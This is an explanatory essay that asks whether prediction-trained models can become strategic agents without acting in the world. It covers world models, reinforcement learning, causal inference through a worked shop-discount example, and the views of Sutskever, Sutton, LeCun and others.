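# Can learned predictive models acquire strategic agency without interactive real-world experience?

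## What does the question mean?

A predictive model is a neural network trained to predict missing or future parts of its data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text that other people wrote. Strategic agency is the ability to choose and revise long sequences of actions towards a goal, in unfamiliar situations and when others respond to those actions. Some researchers expect a network to acquire this ability more or less as a by-product if it learns to predict records of the world well enough. Others hold that a system must first act for itself and learn from what happens.

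To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a network has learned from every record a shop ever produced: till receipts, supplier emails, price changes, staff rotas, and footage from the camera over the door. It has never set a price or placed an order, and the owner now asks it to run the shop.

### How a network learns to predict, and to act

The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training it receives the start of a record and assigns a probability to every possible next item. The penalty, or loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that came next. If that item was "umbrella" and the network had given it a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3; at 50% it would have been about 0.7. The training program uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly,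 then moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss. This step is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, on different pieces of the record. The loss does not include profit, so it treats foolish and shrewd orders the same, provided somebody placed them.

To run the shop, the network needs a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal, to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. The most direct way to get a policy from records is imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. The network learns to predict what the shop's past managers did in each situation, and then somebody carries out its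 predictions. Zhu points to two weaknesses. First, the network trains on situations that the managers' actions led to but works in situations that its own actions lead to, so a small error can lead to a situation the records barely cover, where another error is more likely. Second, the training doesn't push the network to do better than the managers it copies.

Reinforcement learning does push. A reward is a number that scores how things are going, in the shop perhaps the day's profit, and reinforcement learning makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. As Murphy (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so a policy can learn to lose money on umbrellas in May if that brings customers back in June. The data also come from somewhere else. A predictor's training set is finished before training starts. In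 ordinary reinforcement learning the policy's own choices decide what data it gets, and a manager who never opens on a Sunday never finds out about Sundays. (There is an offline variant, which works from a fixed set of records and so gives this up.)

A world model predicts what will happen if a given action is taken in a given situation, such as how many umbrellas will sell if the price goes up to $12. A system can use such a model to try out a plan before committing to it, which *Business World Model* (2026) calls a dry run.

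None of this requires separate networks. Zhu shows that a log in which actions and results alternate can train a policy and a world model at once. Where the next line is something the manager did, predicting it amounts to having a policy. Where the next line is what the customers did about it, predicting it amounts to having a world model. The joint probability of an action a and the observation o that follows it splits in just this way:

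p(a, o | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o | h, a, g)

Internet text contains many descriptions of people's actions and their results, which is a large part of why the hope of building agents from predictive models has some basis. But Zhu also warns that a plausible continuation may not accurately predict what an action would do, and that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliability over long stretches or under unfamiliar interventions. An intervention means setting a variable oneself instead of observing its value.

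### The trouble with "world model"

Much of the literature uses "world model" in other senses. *World Models* (2026), a survey, found no universally accepted definition. It recommends separating predictive world models, which take an action as input and help with decisions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic images or video and may allow no control at all. Developers are divided in the same way. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots, the chip company NVIDIA defines world models by their ability to learn how environments change and generate video of it, while other groups treat the action input as essential. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a looser definition, under which a world model is any persistent, updatable internal representation of some part of the world. An accurate stock ledger inside the network would partly meet that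 definition.

A network trained only on the shop's camera footage might generate convincing video of a rainy Tuesday but have no input for the fact that umbrellas now cost $12. As Zhu notes, a predictor of this kind averages over whatever actions lay behind its data. Planning needs a world model in the narrow sense, one that takes a situation and an action and predicts the consequence. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that results under the different senses are hard to compare, because one researcher judges a world model by how its pictures look and another by whether it makes an agent perform better.

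### What strategic agency looks like from outside

"Agent" is no better defined. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, lists traits instead of choosing among the definitions. These traits include reaching a goal without exact instructions and planning over the long term. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. It requires that a system generate actions, have some model of their outcomes, and adapt when that model changes. The outcome model can range from a set of associations to one that covers what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

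A single action proves little either way, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues. One price cut might belong to a plan, or it might be a habit copied from the log. An observer has to watch a stretch of behaviour, and in the shop there are four things worth watching for:

- **Long horizons.** The model orders in September for December without running out of cash in November.
- **New goals.** The owner, who always wanted profit, now wants to close by March with as little waste as possible, and no record covers that.
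- **Recovery from failure.** A supplier goes bankrupt and the model finds another, or changes what it sells.
- **Response to opponents.** A rival opens across the road and undercuts every price, then reacts to whatever the model does next.

One such test is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, about $15,500 from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds opponents by having three models run machines at the same location. All three made less than they had alone. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, dropped from $14,428 to $10,530.

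Results from real trading are harder to interpret. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models started online businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of the 15 businesses had $1,000 and 77 hours to trade, and that all of them lost money. But few human founders are in profit by their fourth day, so the losses may reflect the shortness of the test more than the models' abilities.

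All these scores measure the ability, but they don't show where it came from, since developers now routinely follow prediction training with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Strategic ability is also different from having goals of one's own. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude's aim of making a profit came from a sentence in its instructions, and a different sentence would have given it a different aim. A system could be a formidable strategist when given a goal without developing any goals of its own. The distinction is a little less clear in practice. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant discounts. If so, a disposition from training was working against the goal in its instructions.

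### Five sources of learning

"Without interactive real-world experience" needs the same care, because there are at least five places a learner can get its lessons from.

| Source | In the shop | What the learner gets | Does the phrase exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video without actions | Camera footage | What tends to follow what, with the causes often out of view | No |
| Records of others acting | Price changes and orders, with the sales that followed | Actions and results, but only the actions others chose | No |
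| Practice in a learned simulator | A model built from the records plays the customers, and the policy tries out prices on it | Results of its own actions, as accurate as the simulator | No, if the simulator's data came from others |
| Practice in games or software with true feedback | A programmed shop game, or writing the stock-control code and running it | Correct results of its own actions, within the program | Borderline |
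| Practice in the physical and social world | Running the shop | Correct results of its own actions, slowly and at a price | Yes |

The distinction between video and action records is not sharp, because an inverse dynamics model can infer the action taken between two observations. After training on a modest amount of labelled footage, it can label the rest. Zhu cautions that several actions may produce much the same outcome. For example, footage that shows umbrellas selling fast on Thursday may not show whether the manager cut the price or the forecast changed.

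Practice in a learned simulator, or imagination training, should count as learning without real-world interaction only if the simulator itself was learned from existing records. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that world models improve when agents collect data in the regions that matter for their decisions. A policy trained in a simulator built that way has had indirect experience of the world, so it would be odd to say it learned purely from records.

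Software is hard to classify as real-world experience. Practice with it is interactive, and the feedback is real, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But nothing wears out, and the learner can start again thousands of times in a morning. In a simulated shop, the customers also behave however the programmers decided they should, so what a model learned there would be true of the program but might not be true of real shops. A live website where clicking "order" leads to a delivery two days later belongs with the physical and social world, even though the learner interacts only with software.

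The phrase "without interactive real-world experience" can be read strictly, to exclude any system that has practiced with true feedback, or leniently, to exclude only systems that have practiced in the physical and social world. A language model trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems is excluded under the strict reading but may well qualify under the lenient one. Two people who agree on every fact about such a model can therefore still give opposite answers to the question.

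### Interaction in training and interaction in use

Murphy separates an agent's internal state, which changes with every new observation, from the parameters of its policy, which a learning algorithm changes more slowly. A shop model with frozen weights can still see umbrellas fail to sell at $12 and drop the price to $9. Ruling out this kind of interaction during use would make the question trivial, since no shopkeeper can recover from a mistake without finding out about it. The dispute is about what has to happen before the model is put to use. Engineers have long built controllers that combine a fixed model with feedback during use. In model predictive control, the controller uses the model to plan many steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again once it sees the result.

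How much a frozen model can learn while in use is less clear. The Claude shopkeeper had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit into the text it could process at once. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models and better tools, including one that displayed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although Anthropic had not trained a model specifically to run a shop. Because the models and tools changed together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Nor does it show continual learning, the lasting improvement from new experience during use that a shop owner would expect of a new manager.

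### The sceptical argument

The case against prediction alone runs as follows.

1. Strategy in unfamiliar situations needs knowledge of what actions cause.
2. That knowledge needs experiments, in which the learner acts and sees the result.
3. Experiments in the real world are slow.
4. A simulator good enough to replace them would already need the ability that is missing.

Therefore a system cannot acquire strategic agency by training on records, even with simulated practice added. It must spend a long time acting in the world.

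The first two premises together imply that a network that has run no experiments cannot be a strategist. The premise about slowness turns this into a claim about time, and the premise about simulators rules out the obvious alternative of running the experiments in simulation.

Premise 1 would be false if a model could acquire strategic agency just by copying skilled people, without separately understanding causes. "Does predicting skilled agents make a model a skilled agent?" addresses this possibility.

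Premise 2 does not specify whose experiments it means. If an earlier manager tossed a coin each week to decide whether to discount umbrellas, the results are in the records, and the network may not need to repeat the trial. "What can recorded data reveal about the effects of actions?" covers this case and confounding, where a hidden factor such as rain affects both the price and the sales. "Can a model learn how to experiment from records of experiments?" discusses whether a model can learn the method itself from reading.

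Premise 3 has plenty of support. Zhu describes real-world trials as slow, expensive and potentially unsafe, and notes that many situations cannot be reset for a second attempt. It is still an open question how many trials a model trained on a large amount of text would need, which is the subject of "How far do slow real-world experiments limit a model that has had none?"

Premise 4 is the least obvious, because predicting how customers will respond to a price is a different task from choosing the price, and a program can enforce the rules of chess without playing well. In the premise's favor, learned simulators tend to be least accurate outside their data, which is where a new strategy would take them. "Does a world model presuppose the agent it is meant to produce?" examines whether prediction and choice are still different tasks once the simulated world contains other strategists.

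We can also test the conclusion directly against evidence, whatever we think of the premises. "What have agents trained only on fixed records achieved?" covers whether any systems exist that should not if the argument is sound. "How much of a language-model agent's strategy comes from prediction, and how much from practice?" is an attempt to separate the two contributions in systems that have had both. "Can learning from new experience itself be learned by imitation?" covers the manager's second month.

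## Who says prediction is enough, and who says it is not?

Few people hold the sceptical argument in exactly that form, and even fewer think that prediction training needs nothing added to it. Those with the most faith in prediction usually claim only that a network trained to predict people could end up doing things that none of those people could do. Some critics want a system to learn from its own actions, while others want it to learn mostly by watching and then to plan. Others think that deep learning, the training of large neural networks by gradient descent, lacks some ingredient that more data wouldn't supply.

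### The case for prediction

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made a well-known argument that a network trained to predict people could surpass them. He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had objected that such a network could at best match them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next word well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so he argued that a network that predicts their writing very well must have learned something about those too. A user could then ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even though the data may include no such person, the network could extrapolate from the ordinary people it does include.

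Suppose the shop's records cover forty mediocre managers, some careful with stock and others good at pricing. If the network has learned that these are separate skills that vary between managers, it may be able to predict what a manager with more of both skills than any of the forty would do. It probably can't if it has only learned forty styles. Sutskever thought the extrapolation should work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely. He also thought it quite likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would not take the exact form of the 2023 prediction recipe.

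A few days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a different argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might give a large number and then the two primes whose product it is. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a network that sees the product first has to factor it to predict them. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the scientists wrote down what their experiment had shown but the network has to predict it. The loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement well after the network is as clever as the people who wrote the text.

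This is a good answer to the claim that the training objective itself limits models to human level. It doesn't follow that any network will exceed that level, because a task can be very demanding and unlearnable. Factoring large numbers may well be an example.

Both arguments leave open where the goals would come from. The pseudonymous writer janus addressed this in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which describes a language model as a simulator, a set of learned rules for how a text continues. In this account, the simulator has no particular goals of its own, but the characters it simulates can have goals and make plans. The same simulator can produce a scheming character in one text and a virtuous one in another. This fits Claude's time as a shopkeeper, when a sentence in its instructions gave it the goal of making a profit. The section "Does predicting skilled agents make a model a skilled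 agent?" discusses how good a strategist such a character can be.

By November 2025, Sutskever had become much less confident in existing training methods. In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform them. He likened models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a student who does nearly as well after only 100 hours to have the better career.

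Sutskever also described a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. This person still spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve partly as a value function, which is a running estimate of how well things will turn out. He was unsure whether prediction training could produce one. His 2023 claim was about a network that predicts *well enough*, so these remarks don't refute it, but they do suggest that he no longer expected more of the same training to produce such a network.

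### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, put the opposing case. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. Their objection is that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from the existing data. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and getting better at predicting its contemporaries would not cure it of that. It would have to test the idea against the world. (The example works best if the records contain no experiments. Today's contain a great many.)

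Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to act through more than text. They also want rewards to come from the results of an agent's actions. In their example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can judge it by eating the cake. If the reward is the expert's opinion, the agent can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Their plan also includes world models. A health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate would change if it recommended a gym, choose its advice accordingly, and correct the model after seeing the actual heart rate.

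Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is impressive evidence for the value of practice, but the practice was in software, so it doesn't show whether an agent has to practise in the physical and social world. They also note that earlier game-playing agents never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality, and that human data gave language models their breadth.

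Sutton's own view is more radical than the joint paper's. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he denied that language models have world models. He argued that they mimic people, who do have them, and so can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel pointed out that a model can be asked how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised by a different reply, meaning it won't change as a result. He also said that predicting the next word isn't a goal, because the predictions don't influence what comes next. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and so no truth for prior knowledge to be about. He concluded that a language model can't even serve as prior knowledge for a later learner.

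It seems to me that this runs together what happens in training and what happens afterwards.

During training, the word that came next provides a truth to check each prediction against, and much of the text records what the world did. The shop's log includes the customers' responses as well as the managers' actions, and training corrects the network on both. Sutton's description fits only the actions. His argument is stronger after training, because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed however wrong its predictions turn out to be. But his paper with Silver defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include a system that adapts to feedback within its context without changing its weights.

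Sutton also argues from how animals learn. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use, and squirrels learn a great deal without schooling. Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it all out alone, so each generation has to start by copying its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this copying a small addition to trial and error. How much the animal evidence matters for strategy therefore depends on whether people learn a skill like running a shop mainly by trial and error, as infants learn to move their arms, or by first copying others, as seal hunters do.

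His remaining argument is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that AI methods that make good use of more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also rely on human knowledge because they learn from human writing, which is finite. Sutton therefore expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

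Patel published a reply, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), which argues that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are continuous. As he put it, imitation is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, a token being a word or part of a word. There is something to this mathematically. Suppose the network samples a guess and gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the recorded word, and the gradient of that is

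∇p = p∇log p

Prediction training follows ∇log p. For any one word, this pushes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning that rewards a correct guess, and only the size of the push differs. But in prediction training the text that follows is the same whatever the network guesses, so the network never finds out what its own guess would have led to. This is the difference Sutton cares about most.

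By 2026 Sutton sounded more conciliatory. He and his former student Khurram Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put fluent language at perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He said that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends, although in practice they have been enemies. Javed had no objection to training on existing data beforehand, only to stopping there. ("Can learning from new experience itself be learned by imitation?" returns to this, along with Steven Byrnes's version of the complaint.)

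Both of them still reject synthetic data, which programs generate to supplement real data. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains so many other agents, and they call this the big world hypothesis. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to repair those simulators whenever they turned out not to match real roads, and that an agent should build and repair its own simulator. So he accepts simulated practice, as long as the agent keeps correcting the simulator from real experience.

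Silver has also left to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars (Vollenweider, 2026, *Era of Experience*).

### Watching first, then planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, shares Sutton's low opinion of language models as a route to general intelligence, but he wants a system to learn most of what it knows by watching. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a design with six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, short-term memory, an actor and a configurator (as listed in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, 2026).

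The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores how bad they would be. The actor then changes its proposal until the predicted cost is low. Memory stores past states and their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

The world model is meant to be a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of the future instead of every pixel. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, explains a recent version for simple robotic actions, LeWorldModel, from LeCun's team. An encoder E turns each image o into a short list of numbers z, and a predictor P takes the current list and an action a and estimates the next list:

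z_t = E(o_t), ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

A good description of an image from the camera over the shop door might keep the number of customers and the state of the umbrella stand but drop the flicker of the lights. With this loss alone, the encoder could score perfectly by giving every image the same description, so training also needs a way to keep the descriptions distinct. Once the model works, the planner takes a starting image and a goal image and searches for the actions that lead from one to the other with the lowest penalty.

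LeCun's plan is attractive because video is plentiful and mistakes made inside a model do no harm. It also doesn't need goals to emerge from the data, because the designers build in the basic costs. But the plan still calls for some experience. The critic, which is part of the cost module, learns to forecast future costs from remembered states and the costs that followed them, and *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* points out that it can't evaluate a predicted state without that history. The same paper cites a criticism that LeCun left the configurator underspecified. This matters for strategy because much of a strategist's work is figuring out what the task now requires.

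LeCun has kept to this programme, leaving Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company built around world models. Mumford thinks the approach might teach robots what a toddler learns by age two, but he is unsure whether it would extend to social situations.

### The missing ingredients

Sarah Constantin argued in *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023) that the machine learning of the day was not on course to produce agents, however well it handled language. In her view, an agent needs a world model, causal inference, and goals that persist when its concepts change. It needs causal inference because choosing an action for its consequences requires knowing what would happen if it acted differently.

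The last of these is the least familiar. Suppose the owner wants to keep the regulars happy, and the network has learned to identify regulars by their loyalty cards. Then a whole office turns out to share one card, or the shop abolishes cards. A human manager would immediately understand what the goal still means, but a system whose goal was tied to card numbers might not. Constantin pointed out that a chess engine trained on one board notation generally can't transfer its knowledge to another. She concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently, and expected AGI with real agency to be more than ten years away.

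Some readers replied that a learner doesn't need a robot to make interventions. It can easily make large numbers of them in a video game, and developers had already trained agents that way. This is a strong reply to the claim that interventions are scarce, but it doesn't settle whether causal knowledge from a game would be useful in a shop. Another reply was that engineers can easily connect a chess network to a vision network and have it play from pictures. But then the engineers have done the translating, which Constantin thought a machine would have to do for itself.

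About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew the essay's main conclusion. She now expected the industry to build, sooner or later, minds that are intelligent in every sense that people are. Her reasons had more to do with money than with any experiment. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI or fund researchers who departed from the prevailing methods, and both assumptions had proved wrong. She still believed that mastery of the physical world has to come through interaction with it. She also still thought that humans and other mammals have some special kind of agency that the models of the time lacked, though she admitted she didn't fully understand what it was.

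Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who expects AGI to take longer than many of his colleagues do, raises a similar doubt in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that human researchers have found only a few of them. Evolution found them through an immense search, with rich feedback on how well each design worked over a lifetime. He judges a system by whether it can come to an idea for itself. In his view, a child mostly works out what chairs are and then attaches the word "chair", whereas language models pick up the concept from people who already have it.

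Demski was much more optimistic about the pace of progress. Benson-Tilsen reports Demski's estimate as roughly a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Yet Demski agreed that prediction alone has a ceiling, set by what people can produce a lot of data for. He was optimistic because of what developers add to prediction. Training on human ratings raises the ceiling to the best answer a rater can recognise. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because a program can keep the reasoning that led to correct answers and train the model to reason like that. In the shop example, the three ceilings would be the best managers in the log, the best plan the owner would approve, and the best plan whose results could be checked against the till.

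Demski also argued that a model could make a lot of progress by combining what people already know. It might draw every conclusion that follows from existing knowledge, add the patterns that the data support but nobody has stated, and repeat. Someone at their live debate objected that he was only addressing one shortcoming at a time and there would always be another. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like.

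The two agreed that models of the time did badly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people do, but they disagreed about how fundamental these problems were. Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained small networks to perform about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on roughly the amount of language a person learns from. He took this as a sign that the method does not inherently need so much data.

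Mumford, a mathematician who has worked on computer vision, draws on the brain to explain why he doubts that prediction is enough. People take about twenty years to become full agents, and the long nerve connections to the frontal lobe, which handles planning, mature over the same period. He compares language models to the back of the brain, which handles the senses and holds a picture of the world, and thinks they lack a frontal lobe. He would connect one language model to several agents, each serving as a frontal lobe and starting as an apprentice to its human co-workers.

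*Beyond Scaling* (2026) uses the same analogy to make the stronger claim that agency can't emerge from more pre-training and that engineers have to build a separate executive layer. It cites patients with frontal lobe damage who remain fluent but can't carry out a plan, much like the person in Sutskever's story. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts brains, which evolved to control bodies and acquired prediction along the way, with language models, which developers train to predict before adding control.

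The patients show that language and planning can be separated in people. That isn't enough to support the argument, because a network has no fixed anatomy and might learn both from the same text. Mumford is also less opposed to deep learning than he sounds. He doubts that it is suited to choosing a sequence of actions, but suggests that JEPA, which is itself deep learning, might be. One of his examples of failure is Claude's office shop, where Claude stocked up on tungsten cubes that didn't sell. By the time he wrote, newer models with better tools had largely ended the shop's loss-making weeks.

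Mumford's point about data is harder to dismiss. Systems can play games against themselves without limit, and robots can learn from video or virtual reality, but it's less obvious where a system would practise office politics. Mumford suggests that novels are the closest thing to a simulator of social life, but he is unsure whether training could use them. Developers already train language models on many novels, so the uncertainty is about how much the models learn from them.

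### How the forecasts have fared

Sutskever said in 2023 that models would get much better at reasoning in several steps, through dedicated training and by thinking out loud. That happened with the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024. He was too cautious about research. He expected a descendant of ChatGPT to offer fruitful ideas, but didn't think this would let people solve problems they couldn't solve before. In 2026 an AI found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales regard the AI as its legitimate author, according to the mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner. An AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed that September, according to *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026).

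These results also make one of the points on which Benson-Tilsen and Demski agreed out of date. Demski had complained that when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model would usually make a basic logical error. At least in mathematics, poor performance on novel problems is no longer a reason to expect slow progress. The results are harder to interpret as evidence about prediction, because developers now give their models a great deal of practice on problems with checkable answers. They are also weak evidence against Sutton, who had already set mathematics apart in 2025, arguing that its rules are given, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

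Silver and Sutton's forecast that experience would become the main source of improvement seems right so far. Sutskever said in November 2025 that the large companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, though his source was posts on Twitter. Sutton also predicted that systems that learn from experience will supersede language models. This has not happened, and the strongest models at the end of 2026 are still trained first to predict human text.

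In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that even a vastly more powerful GPT would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering that question correctly within a year or two. But his wider claim is about acting in the physical world, which takes more than knowing the answer. Constantin's remaining bet, also about the physical world, is that no drug will enter clinical trials without some test-tube experiment before the animal tests, however good the software for predicting proteins becomes.

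### Where they disagree about the facts

A good deal of this dispute is about the words "goal", "experience" and "world model". Some of it would remain even if everyone used the words in the same way:

- Does a network that predicts text very well learn what actions cause, or only what people tend to write after mentioning them? Sutskever's argument needs the first, and Sutton believes the second.
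- Can a network do better than everyone in its records without any feedback on its own attempts? Sutskever thought so in 2023. Demski did not, despite expecting AGI soon, and nor do Silver and Sutton.
- Does practice in games, mathematics and code carry over to shops and offices? Demski expects at least some of it to generalise, whereas Sutton and Javed think that any simulator people write will be far too small.
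- How much experience of acting does a world model need once it has watched enough video? LeCun's plan depends on the answer being "not much".
- Do models generalise worse than people because of their size and training data, or because of the method itself? Demski leans towards the first explanation, and Benson-Tilsen towards the second.

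## What can recorded data reveal about the effects of actions?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about the world into three levels. A theorem shows that knowing every answer at one level almost never settles every answer at the next. Some critics cite it to argue that a network trained on records can learn which things go together but never what an action would cause. How far the theorem supports them depends on which level the records belong to.

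### Seeing, doing and imagining

The lowest level is association, or seeing. Pearl's example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A shop can estimate this from its receipts as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened.

The middle level is intervention, or doing. It covers questions such as what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome y under an intervention as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody sets x from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The top level is the counterfactual, or imagining. For example, if the shop kept the old toothpaste price last week and sold little floss, the owner might wonder whether it would have sold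 more that week at a different toothpaste price.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines these differences precisely with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from other variables and unrecorded background factors. Running the equations unchanged gives the associations. To find the effect of an intervention on x, an analyst replaces the equation for x with a fixed value and runs the rest. For a counterfactual, the analyst runs the altered equations only on background factors that fit what actually happened.

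### A discount that looks harmful

Suppose the shop's log lists weeks without dates, so the season goes unrecorded. High and low season are equally likely. The manager discounts in 10% of high-season weeks, when the shop is busy anyway, and in 90% of low-season weeks. In high season the chance of good sales is 0.8 without a discount and 0.9 with one. In low season it is 0.2 without and 0.3 with. Over 1,000 weeks we would expect this:

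| Season | Discount | Weeks | Weeks with good sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 50 | 45 |
| High | No | 450 | 360 |
| Low | Yes | 450 | 135 |
| Low | No | 50 | 10 |

The log has no season column, so it shows 180 good weeks out of 500 with a discount (36%) and 370 out of 500 without (74%). Discounts look terrible. A network that predicts good sales after 36% of discounts has made no mistake, since that is what happens when *this* manager discounts. But the owner wants to know what would happen if the shop discounted every week:

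P(good | do(discount)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

P(good | do(no discount)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

So discounts help by ten percentage points. The season is a confounder, a factor that affects both the action and the result. Once the log records it, the analyst can use the adjustment formula, in which z stands for the season:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This weights the success rate of discounts in each season by how common the season is. The misleading 36% comes from weighting the same two rates by each season's share of the discounts. Nine in ten discounts fell in low season, so the calculation is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3.

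Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example of the opposite. Of the patients who took a certain drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet if everybody took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly gave it to those it would help. Under their prescribing, 44% of patients survived, which is better than treating everybody or nobody. A system that copied the doctors would therefore do well here without knowing what the drug does. A system that treated everyone because 74% of recipients had survived would do worse than one that treated nobody.

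Even the adjusted figures can't answer third-level questions, such as whether a discount would have rescued a low-season week that had no discount and poor sales. Out of 100 low-season weeks, 20 go well without a discount and 30 go well with one. Discounts might rescue 10 of the 80 poor weeks and spoil none of the good ones, or they might rescue 30 and spoil all 20. The chance that a discount would have saved the poor week is 12.5% in the first case and 37.5% in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two cases, because nobody can run the same week both with and without a discount.

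### What the theorem proves

Suppose the season column is missing again, and a second shop keeps the same kind of log. Its manager tosses a coin each week to decide on the discount, and its customers see discounts as a sign of shoddy goods. Sales are good in 36% of its discount weeks and 74% of its full-price weeks. The two shops' logs are statistically identical, but imposing a discount raises the chance of good sales by 10 percentage points in the first shop and lowers it by 38 in the second. A longer log of the same kind or a larger network wouldn't help tell the shops apart.

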